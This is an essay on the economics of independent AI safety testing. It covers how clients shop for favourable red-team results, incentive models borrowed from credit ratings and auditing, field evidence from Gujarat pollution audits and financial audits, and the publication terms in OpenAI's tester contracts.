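A client can get a misleading pass even from strict and honest testers if it hires several and publishes only the result it likes. Suppose the bank can choose among five red-teaming firms. Each passes an unsafe chatbot 20 per cent of the time and a safe one 90 per cent of the time, and the firms' mistakes are independent. If the bank hires one firm and publishes whatever it finds, a safe chatbot is 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Customers who first thought the chatbot equally likely to be safe or unsafe should, after seeing a pass, put the chance that it is unsafe at 18 per cent.

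Now suppose the bank privately hires all five testers and shows its customers one pass. An unsafe chatbot has a 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, chance of failing all five tests, so the bank has a pass to publish the other 67 per cent of the time. A safe chatbot almost always earns at least one. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and customers should put the chance that the chatbot is unsafe at 40 per cent.

| Private tests | Unsafe chatbot gets at least one pass | Safe chatbot gets at least one pass | Ratio | Chance it is unsafe, given a published pass |
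|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 2.8 | 27% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | over 99.9% | 1.1 | 47% |

The unpublished reports can matter far more than the published one. An unsafe chatbot is about 900 times more likely than a safe one to get one pass and four failures, so a customer who saw all five reports would be nearly certain that the chatbot was unsafe.

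Fees only slightly limit this kind of shopping. A bank that tests until it gets a pass, up to five times, buys an average of 3.4 tests if its chatbot is unsafe and 1.1 if it is safe. Even a bank that knows its chatbot is unsafe can expect to gain from another test whenever a pass is worth more than five times the fee, or $250,000 at $50,000 a test.

If the chatbot failed several tests before it passed, the bank may have been shopping for a pass, or it may have fixed a fault after each failure. In the second case, the last firm tested a better chatbot than the first did. Customers who see only the pass can't tell which happened.

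### Why disagreement between testers matters

People in the credit-rating industry call this behaviour ratings shopping, and several economists modelled it after the 2008 financial crisis. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an asset issuer who looks at several ratings, discloses only the most favourable and then auctions the asset. Every agency gives an honest, unbiased forecast, but the published ratings are too high on average because the issuer selects them.

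The issuer gains more from shopping for ratings when the agencies disagree more. Agencies rate simple assets so similarly that shopping isn't worthwhile, but their ratings of complex assets can differ enough to make it profitable. Skreta and Veldkamp asked why ratings had become inflated only recently, when issuers had paid for them since the 1970s, and concluded that assets had become more complex.

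The five-firm example depends on disagreement in the same way. If all five firms always reached the same verdict, an unsafe chatbot would get a pass 20 per cent of the time, no matter how many the bank hired. If they reached a common verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, the figure would be 44 per cent.

AI safety testing looks like the complex case. Published judges gave Llama 3 attack success rates as far apart as 1.9 and 7.7 per cent on identical responses, and real testers also use different attacks and numbers of attempts. A client that compares testers can therefore exploit large differences in their results.

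### When a tester inflates its results

Testers may also be dishonest. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models credit rating agencies that can misreport what they find. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The agency posts a fee, receives an imperfect private signal of the investment's quality and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Since no issuer pays to publish a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only when it offers a good one.

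Against the fee, the agency has to weigh its reputation. If it gave a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment then defaults, investors ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates when

fee > e × p × R,

where e is the probability that a bad signal is correct, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and R is the future profit the agency loses if investors catch it.

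Suppose an AI tester on similar terms charges $100,000, has $2 million of future profit at stake and is right about 90 per cent of the systems it thinks unsafe. If an unsafe system has a 10 per cent chance of failing publicly, the expected cost of a false pass is $180,000, which is more than the fee, so the tester reports honestly. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected cost falls to $36,000 and lying is more profitable. Reputation is therefore a weak safeguard against rare failures, which tests are also most likely to miss.

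The model probably also overstates how well reputation keeps agencies honest. It assumes that after a default everyone can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption that Bolton and colleagues call somewhat extreme. A bond default is at least public, whereas a chatbot may leak account details without anyone outside the bank finding out. If the leak does become public, the tester can say that it was outside the agreed scope.

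An inflated rating also works only if some investors believe it. The model has two kinds of investor: sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. If an agency gives everything a good rating, sophisticated investors learn nothing from it, so the issuer can profit only from the trusting ones. Inflation becomes more likely as the share of trusting investors grows. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation in booms, when investors check less and failures are rarer, and for large or repeat clients, who bring the agency more business.

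If agencies inflate ratings, the market does worse than it would with no ratings at all, because trusting investors buy too much and the high price drives sophisticated investors away. Adding a competitor can also make things worse. Two honest agencies produce a worse outcome than one honest agency, because the issuer has an extra chance to get a good rating and can suppress the other, though they still do better than a single agency that inflates. Competition does this harm only when there are enough trusting investors, because nobody gains from shopping for ratings if all investors are sophisticated.

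Issuers in the model can also change the product to get a better rating. After a bad rating, the issuer splits the investment in two, makes one part just safe enough for a good rating, and keeps the riskier part itself. The bank does something similar if it leaves the account look-up out of the test and gets a pass for the conversation alone. Unlike the investors, however, the bank's customers are exposed to the part that would have failed, because they use the whole chatbot.

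The condition for inflation applies less directly when payment doesn't depend on the result, which OpenAI says is true of the fees it offers outside assessors. In the model, making clients pay before the agency starts work removes the motive to inflate. But a tester that hopes to be hired again still risks losing future work by reporting a failure, so the value of that work could replace the fee in the inequality. For a tester that takes no money, the value of continued access to models could replace it instead.

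Upfront payment also doesn't stop shopping, because the client can pay for a bad rating and keep it secret. Bolton and colleagues find that the market reaches the best outcome the agencies' information allows if clients pay upfront and agencies must disclose every rating. They add that an agency that has already been paid has little reason to do careful work. If nobody can observe how careful it was, it will do the minimum, and clients who foresee this won't hire it. They therefore want a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods as well.

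### Why silence should count against a company

A disclosure rule is arguably unnecessary here, because buyers should treat silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many and may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller claims "at least six" on the label, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, buyers should conclude that the box is empty.

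The seller can't gain by hiding anything, so even a monopolist with a poor product discloses its quality. Paul Milgrom reached the same result independently in 1981. By this argument, an AI developer with a safety score of 80 would publish it to avoid being mistaken for one with 50. The developer with 50 would then publish to avoid being mistaken for one with 20, and so on down to the worst.

This works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. Buyers know that a seller can count apples, but a bank's customers may not know whether it tested its chatbot. Starting in the mid-1980s, Ronald Dye and other economists modeled sellers who only sometimes have information. In these models, a seller with bad news can hide it by staying silent, because buyers can't tell whether the seller has any news.

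Customers can infer less from a company's silence when fewer companies are tested and customers can't tell which ones were. Suppose half of all chatbots are unsafe, and each tested company takes the test from the five-firm example once and publishes only a pass. If customers know that every company took the test, they should put the chance that a silent company's chatbot is unsafe at 89 per cent. If only half of companies took it and customers can't tell which, the chance is 62 per cent. If one in ten did, it is 52 per cent, so a company loses almost nothing by hiding a failure.

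Companies also have innocent reasons for silence, such as keeping a jailbreak secret until they have fixed it. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, trusting buyers infer nothing from a missing rating and keep their earlier beliefs. A Moody's executive, Brian Clarkson, acknowledged in 2008 that the market didn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

Shopping is harder to deal with than silence because the client does publish something. Grossman assumes that buyers can check a seller's statements afterwards, as they can by opening the box and counting the apples. A strict reader could extend his logic to shopping and assume that any company that doesn't say how many tests it took must have taken many. An honest company would then have to say, "This was our only test." If a bank said this, its customers would have no comparable way to check that it hadn't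 commissioned four other reports.

Grossman also considers products, such as cars, whose quality is too costly to verify but whose breakdowns are easy to observe. For these, a warranty can replace disclosure, because buyers will suspect low quality from any seller who offers less than full cover. The bank could promise to compensate customers for leaked account details, which would be some evidence of its confidence in the chatbot. The promise would be worth less if customers couldn't discover or prove a leak.

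### Paying testers to catch unsafe companies

If testers are lenient because their clients pay them, a government could pay them instead, perhaps with a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled that idea for AI in *Both eyes open* and found that it fails. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must have an auditor. High-quality auditing costs more, so without government money a high-quality auditor makes a profit of −1 and a low-quality one makes 0. In the main example, high-quality auditors catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies and low-quality ones catch none.

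In Bova and colleagues' model, companies see how good their auditor is before they choose whether to develop safely. Those that cut corners move faster and may win the market. The paper focuses on cases where society would be better off if all companies were safe but competition pushes them to take risks. In these cases, a good enough auditor can deter a company from cutting corners.

The bounty fails because a high-quality auditor deters its companies from cutting corners. The auditor therefore catches nobody, earns no bounty and is left with a loss of 1. It cuts its costs by becoming a low-quality auditor, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a high-quality auditor still has no one to catch.

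Under "vigilant incentives", the government instead pays every auditor first and takes the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a high-quality auditor whose companies behave well keeps the money and makes 0.2, while a low-quality auditor whose companies cut corners loses the payment and makes 0, so good work now pays slightly better.

Bova and colleagues then simulated auditors and companies that copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors became high-quality. If companies become safe whoever audits them, a low-quality auditor keeps the full 1.2 while a high-quality one makes 0.2, so auditors grow complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. Where the danger is small, the scheme's strict auditors also slow down companies that society would prefer to move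 fast.

Several assumptions limit how far the result applies to present-day AI testing. It assumes that the government pays the auditors, audits are compulsory, officials monitor incidents well enough to discover what auditors missed, and companies don't compare auditors and pick the mildest. The benefit is also smaller when there are only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number of frontier developers. The objection to bounties doesn't apply to HackerOne's payments for critical findings, since a client that wants to fix its own product has no reason to hide faults from the people it pays to find them.

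### Tests that developers can prepare for

Developers would gain less from shopping among testers if the testers agreed. The obvious way to make them agree is to give them all the same test, but developers can train for a test they know. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this as a game in which a tester chooses how to score a system and the developer then decides what to train it for. The tester wants the system to do well on every task that matters to society but doesn't know what all those tasks are.

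They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome in these circumstances. Suppose ten kinds of misbehaviour matter in a bank's chatbot and the tester knows about six. If the tester publishes a test of those six, the developer has no reason to work on the other four, even if it knows about them.

The tester can do better by picking a task at random and keeping the choice secret until the developer has finished training. A developer who believes any of the ten might come up will use its better knowledge of the tasks to train for all ten, including the four the tester has never heard of.

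How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs about the test. Truong and colleagues show that the shortfall from the best possible system is at most

4 × B × TV.

B is the most that the choice of system can change the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about what the tester will ask are from what matters to society. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If scores run from 0 to 1 and TV is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.2. A developer who correctly guesses that the tester cares about only six of the ten kinds of misbehaviour can neglect the other four without lowering its score.

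A single random task gives a very noisy score, so testers will want to use more. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, but each task also shows the developer what the tester tends to ask. After t rounds of k tasks each, drawn from a pool of N, the limit on the shortfall becomes 4B × kt / (kt + N), where B is the largest possible shortfall and the developer is assumed to start with accurate beliefs about what matters. With 1,000 tasks and ten per round, the limit is 0.36B after ten rounds. After 34 rounds it exceeds B, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. Truong and colleagues conclude that testers have to keep discovering new tasks, because drawing repeatedly from the same pool eventually reveals it to the developer.

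These results are a reason to limit how much the client sees or approves beforehand. For example, Zeo's retests would be a poor basis for public assurance because the client already knows the attacks. However, the model leaves out the developer's power to choose its tester and assumes that the tester acts in society's interest.

Keeping benchmarks private can also make scores a worse guide to user satisfaction. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which six fictional developers compete for users and funding over 40 monthly rounds. It compared public benchmarks with private ones that weighted each skill somewhat differently. In the runs where language models made the strategic decisions, private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three was a clinical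 benchmark meant mainly to measure knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where developers were already strong, so scores rose although users were no better served.

### A simulated tester that sells access

Dave and colleagues also simulated a tester that depends on developers for revenue. They modelled this partly on Meta's private testing of model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Developers could pay for up to ten submissions per round, and only the best score counted. Paying also gave them early access, which moved their beliefs about a new benchmark's scoring weights 70 per cent of the way towards the true values.

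Taking the best of several noisy scores raises the result even if the system never improves. With ten independent, normally distributed scores, the best is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. As in the ratings model, the developer gains more when the measurements vary more.

The researchers ran this market with language models making the decisions and also with simple fixed rules. They completed only two matched comparisons with language models, compared with 30 with fixed rules. In both language-model comparisons, paid access widened the gap between scores and user satisfaction, as expected, but only by 0.011 and 0.008. Those changes are small relative to developers' starting capabilities, which were 0.25 to 0.55 on most skills.

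Other results went against the hypothesis that paid testing would shift market share towards developers that invest in safety. One developer, Apex, gained about 8 percentage points of market share but cut the share of its budget spent on safety by about 2 points, and average safety spending across the market fell by about 1 point. Dave and colleagues attribute Apex's gain to its ability to use the extra submissions. Apex wasn't the richest developer, as two rivals had allowances for submissions more than six times as large.

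Market concentration rose when fixed rules made the decisions and fell when language models did, but neither change was statistically established. The simulation is best treated as a source of hypotheses, as its creators describe it, because it has only two language-model comparisons and many invented parameters. It also includes only one tester and doesn't model that tester's reputation, so it can't show whether competition among testers or fear of exposure would restrain a lenient one.

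### What could make strict testing pay

Customers can make strict testing profitable by checking how a company passed. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, inflating ratings becomes less attractive as the share of sophisticated buyers grows. The bank's corporate customers could ask how many testing firms it hired, who set the pass threshold and whether they can read the reports of any failed tests.

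In *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance*, Josephson and Shapiro (2015) modelled investors who are allowed to buy only securities above a minimum quality, and found that raising the minimum increases rating inflation. A purchasing department that requires a red-team pass but never reads the report could have a similar effect, because it makes a pass more valuable without making a lenient pass harder to get.

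Insurers have a more direct interest in the details, since they pay when a test misses something. Suppose an unsafe chatbot costs its insurer $1 million in claims on average and a safe one costs nothing. If the chatbot passes a single disclosed test, expected claims are about $180,000. If the tested company instead runs five tests privately and reports one pass, expected claims are about $400,000, so an insurer that didn't ask about the other four tests would undercharge by about $220,000. A tester could take on part of this risk by agreeing to pay the client a large sum if it misses a serious fault. Neither arrangement offers much protection against catastrophes so large that no insurer or tester could cover the losses.

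Legal liability can strengthen the same incentives. In the ratings model, a tester that had to pay damages for a false pass would be more likely to be honest, because lying would have a higher expected cost. Bolton and colleagues noted in 2010 that American rating agencies had won most of the cases against them by arguing that ratings were free speech and came with extensive disclaimers. An AI tester whose contract disclaims responsibility for its findings would also be less likely to have to pay damages for a false pass.

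Liability for hiding results has less predictable effects. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) modeled sellers who owe buyers damages if they are caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages or the chance of being caught made sellers disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. Because these damages go to buyers, the result is a weaker guide to the effects of fines or to cases where the people harmed bought nothing.

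Testers can also build a reputation by publishing unfavourable results that nobody paid for. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) modelled credit rating agencies that issue unsolicited ratings, and found that unfavourable ones show investors that an agency can resist the temptation to inflate. Such ratings also let the agency charge companies more, because a company that refuses to buy a rating may get a bad one anyway. An AI tester could try this on a chatbot that anyone can use, at the risk of breaking the developer's terms of service. It couldn't test an unreleased frontier model this way, because only the developer can grant access.

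## Field evidence from pollution audits, credit ratings and financial audits

Economic models predict that clients who choose and pay their testers will get lenient results, but confirming this requires an independent measurement. Industrial pollution is a good test case because a second person can sample the same pipe a few days later. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used such repeat samples in the Indian state of Gujarat to compare the usual system, in which factories hired their own auditors, with one in which factories did not choose their auditors.

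### Pollution audits that cost less than the work

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. In the system the researchers studied, each factory chose and paid a certified audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules allowed a firm to audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

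Factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable. Factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Factories that disclosed what they had paid spent about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported. The regulator's staff thought the audits were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

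The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
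- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same colleges back-checked a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported readings with true ones under both systems.

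### Readings just below the legal limit

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings slightly below the limit. For particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gases, they placed 73 per cent of factories between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit and 7 per cent above it. The back-checks found 19 per cent of factories in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors made up passing readings without taking measurements.

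The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit for all pollutants together, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | According to auditors | According to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| The researchers | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system eliminated about four-fifths of the false passes. If every violation that auditors reported was real, these figures put the audits' sensitivity (the share of violations they caught) at roughly 35 per cent under the old system and 86 per cent under the new one.

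Temporary clean-ups by factories, rather than false reporting by auditors, could explain part of the gap under the old system. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters for the day, while back-checkers arrived unannounced. But auditors also arranged visits in advance under the new system, where the gap was small. Temporary clean-ups also wouldn't explain why so many readings fell just below the limit.

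Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers assigned it than when the factory hired it, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest auditors. A stricter comparison, which subtracted the back-check from each reading, found a difference in the same direction, but the result was statistically uncertain (p = 0.12) because far fewer readings had a matching back-check.

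About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. Several extremely dirty factories in the comparison group explain part of this difference. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

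The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits of the new system at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

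The new system did little to reduce missing reports. Around 30 per cent of factories filed no audit in a typical year under either system, although the penalty could be closure. Some evidence suggests that the factories that filed no audit under the old system were especially dirty.

### Why no single change gets the credit

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. With only 473 factories, the researchers had too few to test each change separately. They also argue that some of the changes would have failed alone:

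- Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee or shared it with the factory.
- Without random assignment, auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency, which would help them get hired again.
- Without a higher fee, randomly assigned auditors couldn't have afforded the laboratory work.

The evidence about two of the changes is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. However, all auditors in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so the estimate depends on what reported pollution would have been without it. Reported pollution had been falling during the first year, perhaps because factories were getting cleaner, or because auditors had noticed that inaccurate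 colleagues went unpunished.

At factories that still hired their own auditors, audit firms reported more accurately if they had recently been back-checked. The risk of getting caught may therefore improve honesty even if the client still hires and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative. They also warn that the whole reform might work less well over time, for instance if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

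### Rating agencies that matched a lenient rival

Credit rating has no equivalent of a back-check, so researchers had to wait for investments to fail. Much of their work concerns collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle loans or bonds and sell the income from them in slices called tranches. The safest tranches usually got the top rating, AAA. When the American housing market fell, many of these ratings collapsed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* counts more than 2,000 downgrades of CDOs and similar products in November 2007 alone. In its data, tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This pattern is consistent with issuers approaching several agencies and dropping the harsher ones, but the paper calls its evidence only suggestive.

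Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, even though investors paid more for tranches with two ratings. If issuers had only been hiding bad ratings, the tranches with one rating should have done worse, so rating shopping alone can't explain the result.

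Griffin and colleagues think "catering" is a better description, meaning that an agency relaxes its own standards to avoid losing business. When a competitor used more lenient assumptions, agencies raised their ratings above what their own models supported. Griffin and colleagues found that these adjustments were reflected in later downgrades, which suggests that they made the ratings worse instead of correcting for risks that the models handled badly. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, also found that the direct output of one agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the agency assigned to 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007.

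The two results on single ratings may both be right, since one concerns early downgrades and the other defaults. Issuers may have sought a second rating for riskier deals that were harder to sell, which would make tranches with two ratings look worse even without catering. Much of the collapse may have come from an honest mistake about house prices, since most of the worst-hit CDOs were full of recent mortgages. Neither possibility explains why agencies adjusted their ratings when a competitor was more lenient.

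Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The distinction between shopping and catering affects which remedies can work. Forcing issuers to publish every rating would expose shopping, because they could no longer hide the bad ones. It wouldn't reveal much about catering, because the agencies may have inflated all the ratings.

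### Companies that replace their auditors

Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. An auditor who finds a serious problem can issue an unfavourable opinion, such as a going-concern warning that the company may not survive. Managers who expect such an opinion have a reason to look for a different auditor, a practice accountants call opinion shopping.

Early American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. They found no general improvement, and some concluded that opinion shopping was futile. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) challenged this conclusion with British data. A failing company may get a bad opinion from its new auditor and still have improved its chances of a clean one by switching. The new opinion should therefore be compared with the one the old auditor would have given, which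 nobody can observe.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) examined 18,445 cases in which American companies kept their auditor and 828 in which they dismissed one. Lennox first estimated how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depended on a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether the auditor was new. Lennox then predicted this chance for every company twice, once with its existing auditor and once with a new one. Companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion was lower with a new one.

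By this measure, opinion shopping motivated 142 of the dismissals, or 17 per cent. Switching lowered the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points in those cases and raised it by 1.7 points in the other 686. Lennox argues that earlier studies missed the effect because they averaged the two groups together.

The figure of 17 per cent may be too high, because it includes every dismissal in which the model predicted better odds with a new auditor, even if the company really switched to save on fees. Still, these dismissals differed from the rest in two other ways. They typically came 28 days before the end of the financial year, when managers would have had a better idea of what the old auditor would write, while the others came 85 days before. Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit, approved 38 per cent of them and 65 per cent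 of the others.

Even successful opinion shopping doesn't prove that the new auditor is lenient. *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, Lennox's study of British companies from 1987 to 1994, found that managers switched auditors to avoid bad reports. It also found that switching itself made reports less accurate, because the new auditors knew less about the company. They could therefore have missed an approaching bankruptcy without being lenient.

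The old auditor may also have been wrong. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) used Lennox's framework to study American companies that moved from one office of an audit firm to another. Companies did avoid going-concern warnings this way, but those that succeeded were more often at low risk of bankruptcy and later reported higher-quality earnings than those that did not, so many of them may have escaped a mistaken warning. An AI company that replaces a tester with one who judges poorly could also claim that the old tester was wrong.

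DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, looked for signs of leniency after companies switched auditors. They studied 1,809 switches between 2004 and 2015 and counted how often managers chose to revise an accounting estimate in a way that raised profits. A company might, for example, decide that its machines will last longer, which lowers the yearly cost of wear. Such revisions appeared in 2 per cent of yearly accounts before a switch and about 4.5 per cent afterwards. Other revisions, such as those that lowered profits or followed a court ruling, didn't become more common.

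Companies that made profit-raising revisions after a switch were also more likely to correct their profits downwards later, so at least some of the new auditors had probably accepted bad accounts. DeFond and colleagues can't tell whether those auditors were complicit or managers had fooled them.

In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found that companies in Spain could get better opinions by changing audit firms. They found no evidence that changing the partner in charge worked, although an earlier study had found that it did in China. Companies can also shop for opinions by keeping an auditor who is already accommodating, as the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) points out.

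### Garages that lose the drivers they fail

Vehicle inspection provides evidence on how competition affects testers. In most American states that outsource emissions tests, private businesses do the testing and drivers choose which one to use. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. Bennett and colleagues conclude that competition encourages illegal leniency, especially where rules restrict price competition.

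The sample is huge, but the researchers didn't randomly assign competitors to facilities. Cars in areas with many garages might also be newer or better maintained, and a higher pass rate doesn't by itself prove that any particular car should have failed. The study does at least show that strict inspectors lose customers.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Pollution readings have a true value and a legal limit, which AI safety tests often lack. If two laboratories sample the same chimney and get very different results, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. But two honest AI testers can disagree just as much because they use different judges.

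Gujarat's auditors had to falsify a reading to turn a failure into a pass, but an AI company can get a pass by choosing a lenient judge or a high threshold, while reporting every number accurately. A second tester who repeated the test with the same settings would confirm the result. Back-checks could catch an AI tester who invented results, but they would expose a lenient configuration only if the second tester used its own judge and attacks.

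Without a true value to check against, leniency is harder to prove but probably easier to obtain. DeFond and colleagues studied accounting estimates partly because honest people can disagree about them, which gives managers a respectable reason to look for a new auditor. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is much more like making an accounting estimate than measuring soot. The evidence is less direct in the trades that most resemble AI testing.

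There are also too few AI developers and testers for an experiment like the Gujarat study, which had 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories in its first year. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and few organisations can test them for severe dangers. Assigning testers at random also achieves less if only two or three have the necessary skills.

It is unclear whether having few testers and few clients makes testers more or less honest. Duflo and colleagues think that reputation is better at keeping auditors honest in concentrated markets, and the vehicle study suggests that testers with fewer rivals face less pressure to be lenient. But a tester with only three possible clients has a strong incentive not to offend any of them, and the rating agencies inflated their ratings even though they had few serious competitors.

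The commercial market, where banks and other businesses hire red-teaming firms, is more like Gujarat's. It has many more potential clients, and outsiders rarely see the reports. One simple check from Gujarat might work there too. A customer who knows what a test cost can check whether the fee would have covered the staff time and computing that the report describes.

Some AI testers, such as METR, also differ in that they refuse payment, although they still depend on developers for access. The Gujarat experiment changed both how auditors were paid and how they were chosen, so it can't show how much refusing payment achieves by itself. It also paid auditors enough to do the work properly, whereas unpaid testers have to find that money elsewhere.

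Finally, Gujarat's factory owners had reason to fear an accurate audit report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10 per cent of the factories in the study that filed audits. Many AI test reports never reach anyone with comparable power over the company, so stricter testing might make the reports more accurate without making the products safer.

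## What published testing agreements let testers examine and publish

Gujarat's factories and auditors worked under public rules, whereas AI testers mostly work under private contracts. OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts in 2025, and in late 2026 several testers described the terms on which they now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic. These documents show who may restrict a test or a report, but not whether anyone did, because a company that approves every report could have signed the same contract as one that blocks every unfavourable report.

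### OpenAI's 2025 contracts

Outside testers of OpenAI's models sign non-disclosure agreements. In November 2025, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements on testing models before release. One clause lets testers use their results for non-commercial research and teaching, but they need permission to reveal confidential information and OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure. OpenAI apparently owns the tester's work under some agreements, since the clause has OpenAI license the right to use the results back to the tester.

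OpenAI defines confidential information broadly. It includes whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. It also includes unreleased models and anything the tester discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the date the tester proposes to publish. The same rule applies to individual versions and snapshots, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

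Suppose a tester finds in March that a snapshot readily helps users break into computer networks, and OpenAI releases a repaired model in May. The finding stays confidential because the March snapshot itself has not been released. From a published report, outsiders could learn how late in development the fault survived and that it took an outside tester to find it. OpenAI could still reasonably object to a report about a fault that no customer will encounter. If OpenAI instead abandoned the model because of the finding, the tester would never be free to publish, because the model would never be released.

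Another excerpt is less restrictive. It probably comes from a different agreement, because it uses different names for the parties. Under its terms, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Two testers of the same public model could therefore have quite different freedom to publish. Readers of their reports would not normally know which contract either had signed, because the terms are also confidential.

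OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. The publication clause gives it broader power, since the clause doesn't limit the grounds for refusing approval or set a deadline for OpenAI's answer. OpenAI cites METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's report on o1 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 as examples of work published after such a review. These examples show that OpenAI does approve substantial reports by outsiders, but not how many reports, if any, it refused.

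Even a few refusals could skew the published results. If testers write ten reports, four of them unfavourable, and OpenAI blocks two of those four, the unfavourable share of published reports falls from 40 to 25 per cent. Readers of the eight published reports have no way to tell that two are missing.

OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the results. This removes one reason for a tester to slant its findings, but OpenAI can still pay a tester in full for a report that nobody outside the company reads.

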